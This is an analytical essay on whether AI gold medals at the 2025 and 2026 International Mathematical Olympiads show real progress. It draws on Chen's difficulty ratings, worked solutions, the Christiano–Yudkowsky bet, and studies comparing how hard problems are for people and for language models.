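Chen rates a problem by working on it and then applying some written conventions. The ratings are for well-trained students, so a problem that is easy for anyone who knows a standard theorem gets a low rating even if many contestants don't know it. Fiddly details raise a rating. Chen first thought problem 1 of 2017 was too easy for the IMO, but then made several mistakes while writing out the solution and gave it a 5 instead of a 0. Having several quite different solutions lowers a problem's rating, because a student needs to find only one.

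Chen also looks at how contestants did, but doesn't always follow the scores. Chen rates problems 2 and 3 of 2017 both at 40, though the average mark was 2.304 on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. Chen thinks the markers were too generous on problem 2, and that it took up so much time that few contestants seriously attempted problem 3. Chen had seen students solve problem 3 when they were given it on its own. Contestants' results did influence the rating of problem 1 of 2005. Chen solved it immediately, but gave it a 20 after finding that students from many top countries had missed it.

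A rating is therefore an expert's opinion, partly informed by human results. Chen doesn't claim the ratings are objective and says, "Don't take them seriously." *MOHS was a mistake* (vEnhance, 2024), a blog post Chen wrote under a pseudonym, complains that the scale started endless arguments among students. The students were also bad at predicting how many people would solve a problem, and some would bet that 75% had solved it and be far off. Chen attributes most of this to ego, but also notes that judging a problem takes time because one has to try it first.

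Comparing a second person's ratings with Chen's gives some idea of the error. *FAQs for Subjective Ratings (MOHs)* is by an olympiad enthusiast who uses Chen's scale as a model and normally rates only problems they have solved. Those ratings average 4.5 points below Chen's. When the same person rated problems they couldn't solve, the ratings averaged 6.7 points above Chen's. The rater's bias shifted by about 11 points, or two steps of the scale, depending on whether they had solved the problem. A gap of 5 points between two ratings therefore means very little, but a gap of 25 is hard to attribute to rater error.

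### What Burnham expected

In the article before the contest, Burnham wrote that all IMO problems require careful proofs and some background knowledge. The harder ones may also need abstraction (working out general truths about the subject), creativity (coming up with something new) and depth (many steps). Burnham thought AI most clearly lacked creativity, and that evidence of it would be the most interesting possible result.

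By then, the best language models could solve problems 1 and 4 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has the same format as the IMO. Google had also announced that Deep Think, an unreleased mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved problem 2. Burnham made four forecasts for the IMO.

| Forecast | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold, if Google publishes its result | 70% | Google announced a Gemini result instead |
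| AlphaProof shows impressive creativity | 5% | Google announced a Gemini result instead |
| A language model solves three problems | 60% | Google's and OpenAI's models each solved five |
| A language model solves problem 3 or 6, or finds a creative solution | 5% | Both models solved problem 3 |

Burnham thought that if AlphaProof won gold, it would almost certainly be because most of the problems could be solved by long, mechanical arguments, and that such a win would be no great advance on 2024. The article said in advance that we might learn nothing from such a medal.

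The language models did much better than Burnham expected. An event with a 5% chance happened, and Burnham had written that a language model solving problem 3 or 6 would be, at a minimum, a leap forward in writing proofs. Arguing three weeks later that the contest had shown little looks like changing the standard after seeing the results. The defence is that problem 3 was nothing like a normal one that year.

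### An unusual paper

The table gives Chen's ratings for the 2024 problems and the 2025 ratings that Burnham used.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 rating | 5 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 35 | 40 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | solved | solved | – | solved | – | solved |
| 2025 rating | 5 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 2025 | solved | solved | solved | solved | solved | – |

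Of the 25 papers from 2000 to 2024, only the 2001 paper had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Problems 3 and 6 are supposed to be the hard ones, and only four of those 50 problems were rated 25 or below. Only problem 6 in 2007 and problem 6 in 2020 were rated 50.

The six ratings for 2025 add up to 130, the same as in 2005, 2014 and 2019, so an average would not have revealed what was unusual about the paper. Among the papers since 2000, only those of 2001 and 2025 had no problem rated between 30 and 45, which is where AI's limit seemed to be. A system that could solve every problem rated up to 25 would score 35 on the 2025 paper, the same as a system that could solve every problem rated up to 45.

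Burnham compared the five solved problems with problems AI had solved before. The USAMO problem that Deep Think solved in May 2025 had a rating of 30. AlphaProof had solved one with a rating of 40 at the 2024 IMO. So while the best AI score at the IMO rose from 28 to 35, the rating of the hardest problem solved fell from 40 to 25.

Models that were already public had also done fairly well on the 2025 problems. *MathArena* (2025), the testing platform's own paper, reports that their overall scores were below 40%. But the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 and got substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5, counting the best of four attempts at each. In each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and picked one by judging a knockout tournament between them. Burnham took this as a sign that extra computation alone would get a model much of the way to a gold medal.

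Some evidence suggested a limit just above this level. Problem 5 of 2024, which AlphaProof failed to solve, has a rating of 35, and Burnham thought it needed real creativity. The model o4-mini-high failed all 100 attempts at it, and the public version of Deep Think failed all six. Six failures don't prove much, since a model that solved the problem a third of the time would still fail six times running in about one case in eleven. The public version was also different from the one that won gold.

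Burnham concluded that the 2025 result placed AI's ability between "medium" and "brutal", and that the main advance was in reliability. Each company submitted one solution per problem, and all five were complete. It was also unclear whether the language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because the paper had no problem near 40 for them to try.

### "Do the obvious thing"

Ratings can only show that problem 3 was fairly easy. To see why, it helps to work through it, which takes some number theory but no clever idea. The problem concerns functions $f$ that turn positive integers into positive integers, such that

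$$f(a) \text{ divides } b^a - f(b)^{f(a)} \quad \text{for all positive integers } a \text{ and } b.$$

Contestants had to find the smallest number $c$ for which $f(n) \le cn$ always holds, whichever of these functions one chooses.

The condition holds for every $a$ and $b$, so we can simplify it by setting $b = a$. Then $f(a)$ divides $a^a - f(a)^{f(a)}$. Since $f(a)$ also divides $f(a)^{f(a)}$, it divides $a^a$. In particular, $f(p)$ is a power of $p$ for every prime $p$.

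Primes look useful, so the natural next step is to try more of them. Suppose $f(p) > 1$ for some prime $p$. Putting $a = p$ into the condition and using Fermat's little theorem, which contestants know, shows that $p$ divides $b - f(b)$ for every $b$. If $f(p) > 1$ for infinitely many primes $p$, then $b - f(b)$ has infinitely many prime factors, so it must be zero, and $f(n) = n$ for all $n$. Otherwise $f(q) = 1$ for every large prime $q$, so any prime $p$ with $f(p) > 1$ must divide $q - 1$ for every large prime $q$, which is possible only if $p = 2$. So unless $f(n) = n$ for all $n$, $f(p) = 1$ for every odd prime $p$.

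If $f(n)$ had an odd prime factor $r$, we could take $a = n$ and $b = r$ in the condition. Since $f(r) = 1$, $r$ would then divide $r^n - 1$, which is impossible. So $f(n)$ is always a power of 2, and because it divides $n^n$, it equals 1 whenever $n$ is odd.

For even $n$, try the smallest odd prime, $b = 3$. Now $f(n)$ has to divide $3^n - 1$. The largest power of 2 that divides $3^n - 1$ is four times the largest power of 2 that divides $n$, which is another standard result, so

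$$f(n) \le 4n.$$

We still need a function that reaches this limit. One is $f(n) = 1$ for odd $n$, $f(4) = 16$, and $f(n) = 2$ for all other even $n$. The answer is $c = 4$.

Each step came from substituting something simple and seeing what happened. According to Burnham, both AI solutions followed Chen's reference solution with minor variations. Burnham added that language models had been good at this kind of work for some time, found the same style in problems 4 and 5, and called problem 2 a "total grind".

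Problem 6 was very different. Contestants had to place rectangular tiles on a $2025 \times 2025$ grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stayed uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. A natural first try leaves the diagonal uncovered and fills the rest of each row with one long tile on either side of the gap. The first and last rows need only one tile each, so the total is $2 \times 2025 - 2 = 4048$. The best arrangement uses far fewer tiles, but no substitution leads to it, and a contestant who finds it still has to prove that it is optimal. Burnham inferred from the marks that no language model had even found the right number.

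### The replies

One objection is that the argument depends on one person's ratings, published after the contest. Chen's list of June 2025 stopped at the 2024 IMO, and the contestants' scores and the AI results came out soon after the 2025 problems did. A rater who knows that two AI systems have solved a problem might well judge it easier.

Chen seems to have formed this opinion earlier, though. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) describes how Chen helped to mark problem 3 at the 2025 contest. Markers have to try their problem before they see any scripts. Chen woke at five in the morning, started on it, and had a full solution by six. Chen normally feels lucky to solve a problem 3 or 6 within four and a half hours, and so realised that the jury had misjudged this one and that the medal boundaries would be high. Chen wrote this account two weeks later, but the gold boundary did rise, to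 35.

The official scores support the same conclusion without relying on anyone's ratings. In a blog post quoted in ilreb's discussion thread *Maxproof* (2026), the writer doubts that the MOHS scale is rigorous enough for Burnham's charts, but finds that problem 3 of 2025 had by far the highest average mark of any problem 3 or 6 since 2000. Problem 6 of 2025 was the fourth hardest problem over the same period.

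Small errors in the ratings would not change the conclusion either. If problem 3 deserved a 30 instead of a 25, it would only match the USAMO problem that Deep Think had already solved. The rating would have to be ten points too low for problem 3 to be harder than anything a language model had solved before, and twenty points too low for it to be harder than anything AlphaProof had solved. A stronger objection is that Chen rates difficulty for students, which may not match difficulty for machines. The language models had some trouble with problem 1 of 2025, the easiest for people.

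A better reply is that solving medium problems reliably, rather than sometimes, was itself a large advance. If a system has the same independent chance $q$ of solving each of five problems, its chance of solving all five is $q^5$. That is about 3% when $q = 0.5$, and it reaches 50% only when $q \approx 0.87$. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because Google's model, OpenAI's model and Harmonic's formal system all solved the same five.

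Burnham agreed that this was a real accomplishment. No computer program could check proofs written in ordinary English, so the models needed a way to tell a sound argument from a flawed one, and that ability would be useful well outside mathematics.

However, "single submission" limits only what the markers see, and a system can still write many proofs in private and choose among them. The two companies also had their proofs marked differently. Three former IMO medallists independently marked each of OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on the score, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. IMO graders marked Google's. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's volunteer graders objected to companies calling such results "officially graded", because asking a few individual markers is not the same as going through the contest's full process.

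The third reply concerns the kind of system. Google DeepMind (2025) called it a significant advance that a general language model had reached gold a year after specialised programs, with more time and human help, had reached silver. Burnham had said before the contest that if a language model won silver or gold, it would probably have closed some of the gap with AlphaProof in writing proofs. By that standard, the result showed progress. A general model could do most of what had needed a specialised one, but the result did not show whether it could solve a problem as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof had solved.

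### What the 2026 results add

Problem 6 of 2025 stayed difficult for some time. The thread that ilreb started in June 2026 is about a newer system, MaxProof, which got full marks on the first five problems of the 2025 paper and no marks on the sixth. Its total was the same 35 points that systems had scored eleven months earlier, as one would expect if Problem 6 was far harder than the other five.

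The 2026 IMO included the hard problems that had been missing. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad, only one of the six British students solved problem 3, and the other five got one mark between them. Only one solved problem 6. The American team came second, but only two of its members solved problem 3, according to the IMO results. The British averages on these two problems were close to the British averages on problems 3 and 6 in 2024, which Chen rated 45 and 40. This is a rough comparison between two small teams, but it suggests that the AI systems with perfect scores in 2026 solved at least one problem about as hard as the hardest one AlphaProof solved.

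On this evidence, Burnham was right that the 2025 paper could not show how much AI had improved, and clearer proof of new ability came a year later. But people who saw the 2025 medals as a sign of rapid progress were right about what came next. The two views are compatible, because an uninformative paper is not evidence that progress is slow. The 2025 models may already have been able to solve problems rated 35 or 40, and running them unchanged on the 2026 paper would help to show whether they could.

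Cline, which makes AI coding software, tested several models on the 2026 problems for *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* and took each model's best mark from several attempts at each problem. That is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can solve a given problem at all, which is what matters for the fourth position. It can't show the reliability that Burnham thought was the real achievement of 2025.

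### A bet about the hardest problem

If an AI can win a gold medal because the paper happens to suit it, a forecast about gold medals is partly a forecast about the paper. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, ran into this problem in 2021 when they tried to bet on their disagreement about the pace of AI. Christiano set out the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

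Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky would get $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit of credit if it happened, and Christiano would get $\log_2(0.92/0.84) \approx 0.13$ bits if it didn't.

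Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the "single hardest problem" in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no number for this, so it was a separate forecast and not a condition of the bet. To avoid arguments later, Christiano defined the hardest problem as problem 6, with two exceptions. Problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things, often need an original idea, while computers can solve many geometry problems by calculation.

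Christiano gave gold the higher probability because a machine might get a lucky paper. It might be able to solve the two easiest problems, geometry problems, and a few types of algebra and number theory problems, but not an original combinatorics problem. In a later comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the prediction market about the bet, Christiano estimated that these abilities would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. If the years are independent, a machine with the same abilities each year would have a 34–59% chance of at least one gold in four attempts.

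The same comment set out how Christiano would judge the result:

- The developers had to fix the system before the contest and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It had four and a half hours for each day's problems.
- It could write many proofs but had to submit one, and only complete solutions counted.
- A company could not make a hundred separate attempts and report the best.

According to a comment under the original post, the market resolved to yes after the 2025 announcements and Christiano confirmed it, which meant Yudkowsky had won. The forecast about the hardest problem had a different result. The table below shows the result of applying Christiano's rule to each year, with the MOHS ratings for comparison.

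| Year | "Hardest problem" under the rule | Its rating | Highest rating on the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 40 | 40 |
| 2023 | 3 | 30 | 45 |
| 2024 | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| 2025 | 6 | 50 | 50 |

The rule changed the outcome in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, but because that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof did not solve it. In 2025 AI won gold, but neither Google's model nor OpenAI's solved problem 6, the hardest problem. Christiano had written in 2022 that a gold medal without the hardest problem would change his views less than one that included it.

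The rule was still crude. In 2023 problem 6 was geometry, so the target dropped to a problem rated only 30, easier than that year's problem 5. Commenters also pointed out that a problem in the hardest slot might be easy for a machine. For example, a program with the right algebraic tool can prove problem 3 of 2005 in one line. Christiano suggested asking someone who had not seen any machine's results to pick the problem that looked hardest for a machine. Burnham's 5% forecast, which was for problems 3 and 6, would have benefited from the same change because position on the paper was misleading in 2025.

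Another commenter proposed requiring a system to solve all six problems. That would have excluded the 2025 results, but on the 2001 paper a system could have got full marks without solving any problem rated above 25. A better milestone would specify a level of difficulty, who judges it and when. For example, it could require an AI to solve a new problem that an expert rated at 40 or more before seeing any results. Of the 25 papers from 2000 to 2024, 20 had such a problem. The 2025 paper had one too, but it was rated 50, which is so hard that failing to solve it was almost no evidence of whether a system could solve a problem rated 40.

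## Are problems that are hard for people hard for AI?

Medal boundaries, converted scores and expert ratings all describe how hard a paper was for people. Anyone who uses them to adjust an AI system's score assumes that the paper was about as hard for the system. This assumption matters more than the choice of formula, because any error in it directly affects the adjusted score.

In the simple model from the opening section, let $D_H$ be a paper's difficulty for people and $D_M$ its difficulty for a machine. The machine's raw score changes by $\Delta A - \Delta D_M$ from one year to the next, but human results reveal only $\Delta D_H$. Correcting the score with them gives

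$$\Delta S + \Delta D_H = \Delta A + (\Delta D_H - \Delta D_M).$$

The bracket is the error. For 2025, an error of only 1.4 points would account for the whole gain that equating left Google.

A difference between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI doesn't always cause an error. If AI systems lose three more points than equally good contestants on every paper's combinatorics problems, those three points are part of $D_M$ in both years and cancel out. Differences can also cancel within a paper. In 2024 Google's systems solved problem 6 but not problem 5, and their total would have been the same if they had solved 5 but not 6.

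Ranking, equating and Chen's difficulty ratings all depend fully on the assumption that problems that are hard for people are also hard for AI. Linking two papers by running the same unchanged AI systems on both avoids this assumption, because the difficulties then come from AI results.

### Differential item functioning

A word problem about cricket scores may be harder for students who have never seen cricket, even if they are just as good at mathematics as the students who have. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning: a problem is harder for one group than for another group of equal overall ability. If $X_j = 1$ means that a solver gets problem $j$ right and $\theta$ is the solver's ability, the problem has it when

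$$P(X_j = 1 \mid \theta, \text{AI}) \neq P(X_j = 1 \mid \theta, \text{human}).$$

The condition on $\theta$ is essential because a model that fails a problem most contestants solve may simply be weak. We need to know whether it does worse on that problem than equally weak contestants.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used a test that would also work for people and machines. The analyst fits the Rasch model to each group separately, which gives every problem a difficulty $b_j^H$ for people and $b_j^M$ for AI. The two scales have different zeros, so the analyst picks a set $K$ of anchor problems that seem equally hard for both groups and uses them to line up the scales. The shift for any other problem is

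$$\Delta b_j = (b_j^M - b_j^H) - \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}(b_k^M - b_k^H).$$

Ignoring the uncertainty in the anchors, dividing by the standard error gives

$$z_j = \frac{\Delta b_j}{\sqrt{SE(b_j^M)^2 + SE(b_j^H)^2}},$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual by chance. Some problems will pass that limit by luck when there are hundreds of them, so Dhar and colleagues also applied a standard correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms at 5%.

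For example, suppose a problem's difficulty is 2.5 on the AI scale and 0.5 on the human scale, and the anchors average 0.6 higher on the AI scale. The shift is $2.5 - 0.5 - 0.6 = 1.4$, so an AI system's odds of solving the problem are about a quarter of an equally able person's.

Even a difference that large is hard to detect at the IMO. If eight models attempt a problem and half of them solve it, the standard error of its difficulty for AI is about 0.71. Sampling error from the 600 or so human contestants adds almost nothing to that, so $z$ for the difference is barely 2. About a hundred models would reduce the standard error to 0.2, if they were independent. It is also hard to find anchor problems for aligning the human and AI scales. A paper has only six problems, and strong contestants and strong models both get full marks on the two easy ones, so those two provide little information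 about the alignment.

In a larger study, Dhar and colleagues gave about a hundred language models the same 250 school mathematics questions in 11 languages and ranked the questions by difficulty in each. Some questions kept almost the same rank in every language, while the least stable had a standard deviation of 92 places. The German and Russian rankings agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.72), but the French and Telugu rankings hardly agreed (0.19). The mathematics was the same in every language, so even translation can change which questions are hard for models. Google's 2024 systems also worked from translations of the problems into formal languages.

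### Problems 5 and 6 in 2024

At the IMO, what was hard for people and what was hard for AI differed most clearly in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestants solved, but failed problem 5, which about a third of them solved. The British and Indian teams together scored 59 of 84 points on problem 5 and 16 of 84 on problem 6, and none of their twelve students solved problem 6.

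Comparing Google's AI with contestants who had similar totals gives a rough version of the test above. Three members of the Indian team scored between 30 and 32, slightly more than Google's 28. According to the IMO, each of them scored seven points on problem 5 and two on problem 6.

One system's results on two problems could still be a fluke, and the proofs are better evidence than the marks. Problem 6 was about functions $f$ on the rational numbers for which, whatever $x$ and $y$ are, at least one of these equations holds:

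$$f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y \quad \text{or} \quad f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).$$

Contestants had to show that $f(r) + f(-r)$ takes only a limited number of different values and find the smallest limit that always works. A person would normally start by proving general facts about such functions, for instance that they never take the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given condition repeatedly, which led to what Epoch AI calls a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. Each use of the condition leaves two possibilities, so ten uses can leave up to 1,024 combinations, which a program can work through but few people would attempt in an exam. The official marking guide has seven solutions to the problem, and none of them looks like AlphaProof's.

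Problem 5 involves no similar routine work. A snail tries to get from the top row to the bottom row of a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last has one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top row but remembers where the monster was. How many attempts does it need to be sure of getting across?

The answer is three. On the first attempt the snail walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. If the monster isn't at the edge, on the second attempt the snail passes it on the left, goes down to the third row, steps right so that it is directly below the monster, and walks straight down. That column already has its one monster, so the rest of it is safe. This route fails only if the third row's monster is in the cell diagonally below and to the left of the first monster, and then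 the same route on the right works. If the first monster is at the edge, the snail can follow a staircase-shaped path and still needs at most three attempts. Two attempts aren't enough, because the first cell the snail enters in the second row may hold a monster, and so may the first cell it enters in the third row on its next attempt.

The whole argument fits in a paragraph, but to find it, a contestant has to think of using the known monster as a shield. The two problems that AlphaProof missed, 3 and 5, were both combinatorics, and Burnham thought that both required contestants to understand some deeper structure.

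Contestants' scores may also make problem 6 look harder than it was, because they partly reflect exam tactics. Burnham notes that problems 3 and 6 have such a reputation for difficulty that many contestants might do better to skip them and spend the time on easier ones. Google's systems had up to three days, so they didn't have this reason to skip problem 6.

### Problem 1 in 2025

None of the publicly available models that *MathArena* tested on the 2025 paper solved problem 1, the easiest for people, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3.

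The British team scored 41 of 42 points on problem 1 and 24 of 42 on problem 3. Based on those marks, the Rasch model gives odds of about 31 to 1 that someone who solved only one of the two would solve problem 1. Problem 1 was harder for the field as a whole than for the British team. In 2025, 453 of the 630 contestants got a medal or an honourable mention, which goes to anyone without a medal who gets full marks on at least one problem, so at most 72% can have solved problem 1.

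In the problem, which *IMO 2025 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2025) gives, a line is "sunny" unless it is parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line $x + y = 0$. Contestants had to find how many of $n$ lines could be sunny if the lines together covered a triangular array of points with $n$ points along each side.

The triangle has $3n - 3$ points around its edge. A line that doesn't run along a side meets at most two of these points, so $n$ such lines meet at most $2n$, which is too few when $n$ is greater than 3. At least one line must therefore run along a side. Each side is parallel to one of the forbidden directions, so that line isn't sunny. Removing it leaves the same puzzle with one fewer line and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the puzzle to $n = 3$, where contestants can check by hand that the number of sunny lines can only be 0, 1 or 3.

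Like the snail problem, this one needs a small idea and hardly any calculation, whereas problem 3 of 2025 could be solved by one routine substitution after another. This difference fits Burnham's account of what AI found hard, but that's only one possible explanation, because a solver can also lose marks on problem 1 by being careless with the small cases.

The experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved both problems. Google's was a version of Gemini, the same family as the public model that failed. A problem can therefore be unusually hard for one AI system but not for a stronger model in the same family from about the same time. A single correction for all AI systems is doubtful, because they may differ from one another as well as from people.

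Luo and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each model $m$ and each question $i$ a position on a map, $z_m$ and $w_i$. If $p_{mi}$ is the chance of a correct answer and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, their formula is equivalent to

$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1 - p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert.$$

The last term is the distance between the model and the question, and a longer distance lowers the chance of a correct answer. In principle, contestants could be placed on the same map. A question's difficulty for people would be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI if AI systems and people occupied separate regions. If the two groups overlapped, an AI system would differ from a contestant no more than contestants differ from each other.

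### Which problems did models miss in 2026?

The 2026 results are more reassuring. The strongest systems got full marks, so only the results of weaker ones can show which problems were hardest for AI. Cline tested eight models. Two were close to perfect, and the other six scored between 16 and 35 points. The table compares their average marks with those of 18 contestants from China, Singapore and Britain, calculated from the results published by the IMO and the British Mathematical Olympiad. The bottom row gives Cline's figures for the median mark on each problem across all contestants.

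| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 | Problem 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, mean | 7.0 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| 18 contestants, mean | 7.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| All contestants, median | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The models and the 18 contestants differ by less than one mark on every problem. Both groups lost most of their marks on problems 2, 3 and 6. The model GLM 5.2 got full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5 and none on the others. A British bronze medallist got the same marks, plus one mark on problem 6.

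Some of the agreement is to be expected, since any competent solver does better on problem 1 than on problem 6. The order of the three harder problems is less clear. The contestants did worst on problem 3 and the models on problem 6, but the gaps are too small to mean much with so few solvers. Kimi K3 solved problem 3 but got only four marks on problem 2, whereas three members of the Singapore team solved problem 2 and none solved problem 3.

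Human contestants can also have uneven results. One member of the winning Chinese team scored zero on problem 2 and full marks on problem 6, and won gold with 32 points. AlphaProof's pattern in 2024 would look less strange if a few contestants had similar results every year.

Cline's marks are imperfect evidence because language models did the grading, and counting only the best attempts inflates the scores of inconsistent models. The 18 contestants also come from three of the strongest teams. The typical contestant got two marks on problem 5, where the models averaged 6.5, so the models resemble good contestants much more than average ones. This supports correcting an AI system's result with scores from the top of the field rather than the mean score.

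### Correlations over thousands of questions

Six problems are too few to show a general pattern, but researchers have compared human and AI difficulty on much larger sets of questions. They usually report a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In *RIDE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 35 language models answer 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. They used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the language models, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with DeepMath's difficulty ratings. This means that if we pick two questions with different ratings, the higher-rated one is harder for the models only a little over 60% of the time. The plain error rate gave the same correlation, as expected when every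 model answers every question.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from thousands of open models on six benchmarks to compare Rasch difficulties with several signs that a question might be hard for people. These signs included the question's length, the length of its answer, the number of steps in its solution and its intended school grade. The table gives the paper's highest and lowest reported correlations, along with those from the RIDE study.

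| Study | Models | Questions | Measure of human difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | 4,437 | 1,324 (MATH) | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| Kordi and colleagues | 5,870 | 1,319 (GSM8K) | Steps in solution | 0.49 |
| Li and colleagues (RIDE) | 35 | 2,000 (DeepMath) | Difficulty rating | 0.34 |
| Li and colleagues (RIDE) | 11, all Qwen | 2,000 (DeepMath) | Difficulty rating | 0.28 |
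| Kordi and colleagues | 4,437 | 1,324 (MATH) | Steps in solution | −0.08 |
| Kordi and colleagues | 4,359 | 12,032 (MMLU-Pro) | Length of answer | −0.28 |

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what makes a task hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. That may be true, but most of their measures are poor indicators of how hard people find a task. A long answer isn't necessarily a hard one, and the snail problem has a short solution that two-thirds of the world's best young mathematicians didn't complete. On the MATH benchmark, the length of the answer and the number of steps gave quite different correlations, so they can't both be good measures of difficulty for people. The better measures, such as experts' ratings of the science questions in the ARC benchmark, also had only weak positive correlations with difficulty for the models.

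The RIDE figure has a similar problem. DeepMath's ratings follow a scale from Art of Problem Solving, an American organisation for students who enter mathematics competitions. Researchers now often have language models apply that scale, so a rating may be a model's estimate of how hard people would find a question. Medal boundaries and equating depend on the share of people who solved each question, which neither study's mathematics results use.

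Difficulty is much more consistent from one AI model to another than between models and people. Kordi and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by estimated difficulty and tested the Qwen3 models, which had not been used to make the estimates, on them. The models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. A question's difficulty for AI is therefore fairly consistent, at least among these models.

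### Why the correlations may be too low

Two things can make a correlation look weaker than the true relationship. One is measurement error. If the two measures of difficulty have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, meaning the share of their variation that isn't noise, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}.$$

The other is a narrow range of difficulty. Height is closely related to success at basketball in the general population, but much less so among professionals, who are nearly all tall. In the same way, people and models will agree that olympiad problems are harder than school exercises, yet may disagree about which of two olympiad problems is harder. If the questions vary only $u$ times as much in human difficulty as a broader set, the correlation among them falls from $r$ to

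$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}.$$

Suppose the true correlation over a wide range of mathematics is 0.7. If a test contains only hard questions, with half the usual spread in difficulty, the correlation drops to 0.44. If the ratings and the models' results on those questions have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, it drops again to 0.29, which is below the 0.34 found in the RIDE study. These values are made up, but DeepMath does consist of hard questions, and its ratings are unlikely to be very precise. The correlation could therefore be strong over a wider range even though the observed one is weak.

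However, a correction for an IMO paper has to work within the narrow range of difficulty of IMO problems. If people and AI disagree about how hard problems 3 and 5 are, their agreement about school exercises doesn't help.

Weak models can also lower the correlation because they fail nearly every hard question, which is also why they are poor at linking papers. They also make mistakes that have little to do with mathematical depth, such as arithmetic errors. The 35 models in the RIDE study answered between 13% and 95% of the questions correctly. The best model missed only about 100 of the 2,000 questions, so the weaker models largely determined how the other 1,900 or so were ranked by difficulty.

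Wording can matter as well. In the same study, Li and colleagues rewrote questions without changing the reasoning they required, and the models' accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on easy questions, 13 on medium ones and 19 on hard ones. In one case, a model solved a question about a table tennis tournament but failed a slightly more formal version. Rewording may therefore affect models more than people, but the researchers assumed that the rewritten questions were no harder for people and didn't test them on anyone. Some of the original questions may also have been in the models' training data.

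Both studies mostly used models far weaker than the best systems of late 2026. A more relevant test would compare current models' results with marks on individual IMO problems, which the organisers publish for every contestant. *MathArena* has released responses from 104 systems to 1,734 individual questions, so much of the AI data already exists.

### Research problems in First Proof

The best evidence on how recent AI systems perform in research mathematics comes from First Proof, a test organized by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several systems on ten problems that had come up in researchers' own work. The researchers had solved these problems but not yet published the solutions. Only publicly available models could take part, and about 30 mathematicians assessed the answers.

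The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on how strictly one treats small flaws, and no system solved the other three. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, said it was "unclear whether the unsolved problems were necessarily harder than the others" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). She thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from existing publications, either in subject or in the ideas needed for the proof.

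Several systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof of a similar result, in places copying phrases line by line without citing the paper. A mathematician who didn't know that paper might have found the problem very hard. Knowing the literature should help less at the IMO, because the organisers discard any problem that resembles something already published, according to TBPN Digest.

Another solution resembles AlphaProof's. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that one system succeeded with a strategy that the problem's authors had considered and found too tedious to pursue. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ETH team, said some failed attempts lacked one unexpected idea, while others had the right approach but didn't get through all the details.

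First Proof can't measure differential item functioning, because no group of people sat the test. Each contributor chose a problem they had already solved, so the human score was ten out of ten by design. Williams's remark is an expert's impression of three problems, but it is consistent with the IMO evidence that a problem's difficulty for AI depends on what kind of work it requires, not just on how many people could solve it.

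### Corrections by type of problem

Human results are most likely to overstate the difficulty for AI when a problem has a long but routine solution. AlphaProof's problem 6 was one case, and geometry may often be another. Language models can turn a geometry problem into coordinates and work through pages of algebra, which usually takes too long for a contestant. If a paper has more such problems than the previous one, the drop in contestants' scores will overstate how much harder the paper is for an AI system, and the correction will give the system too much credit.

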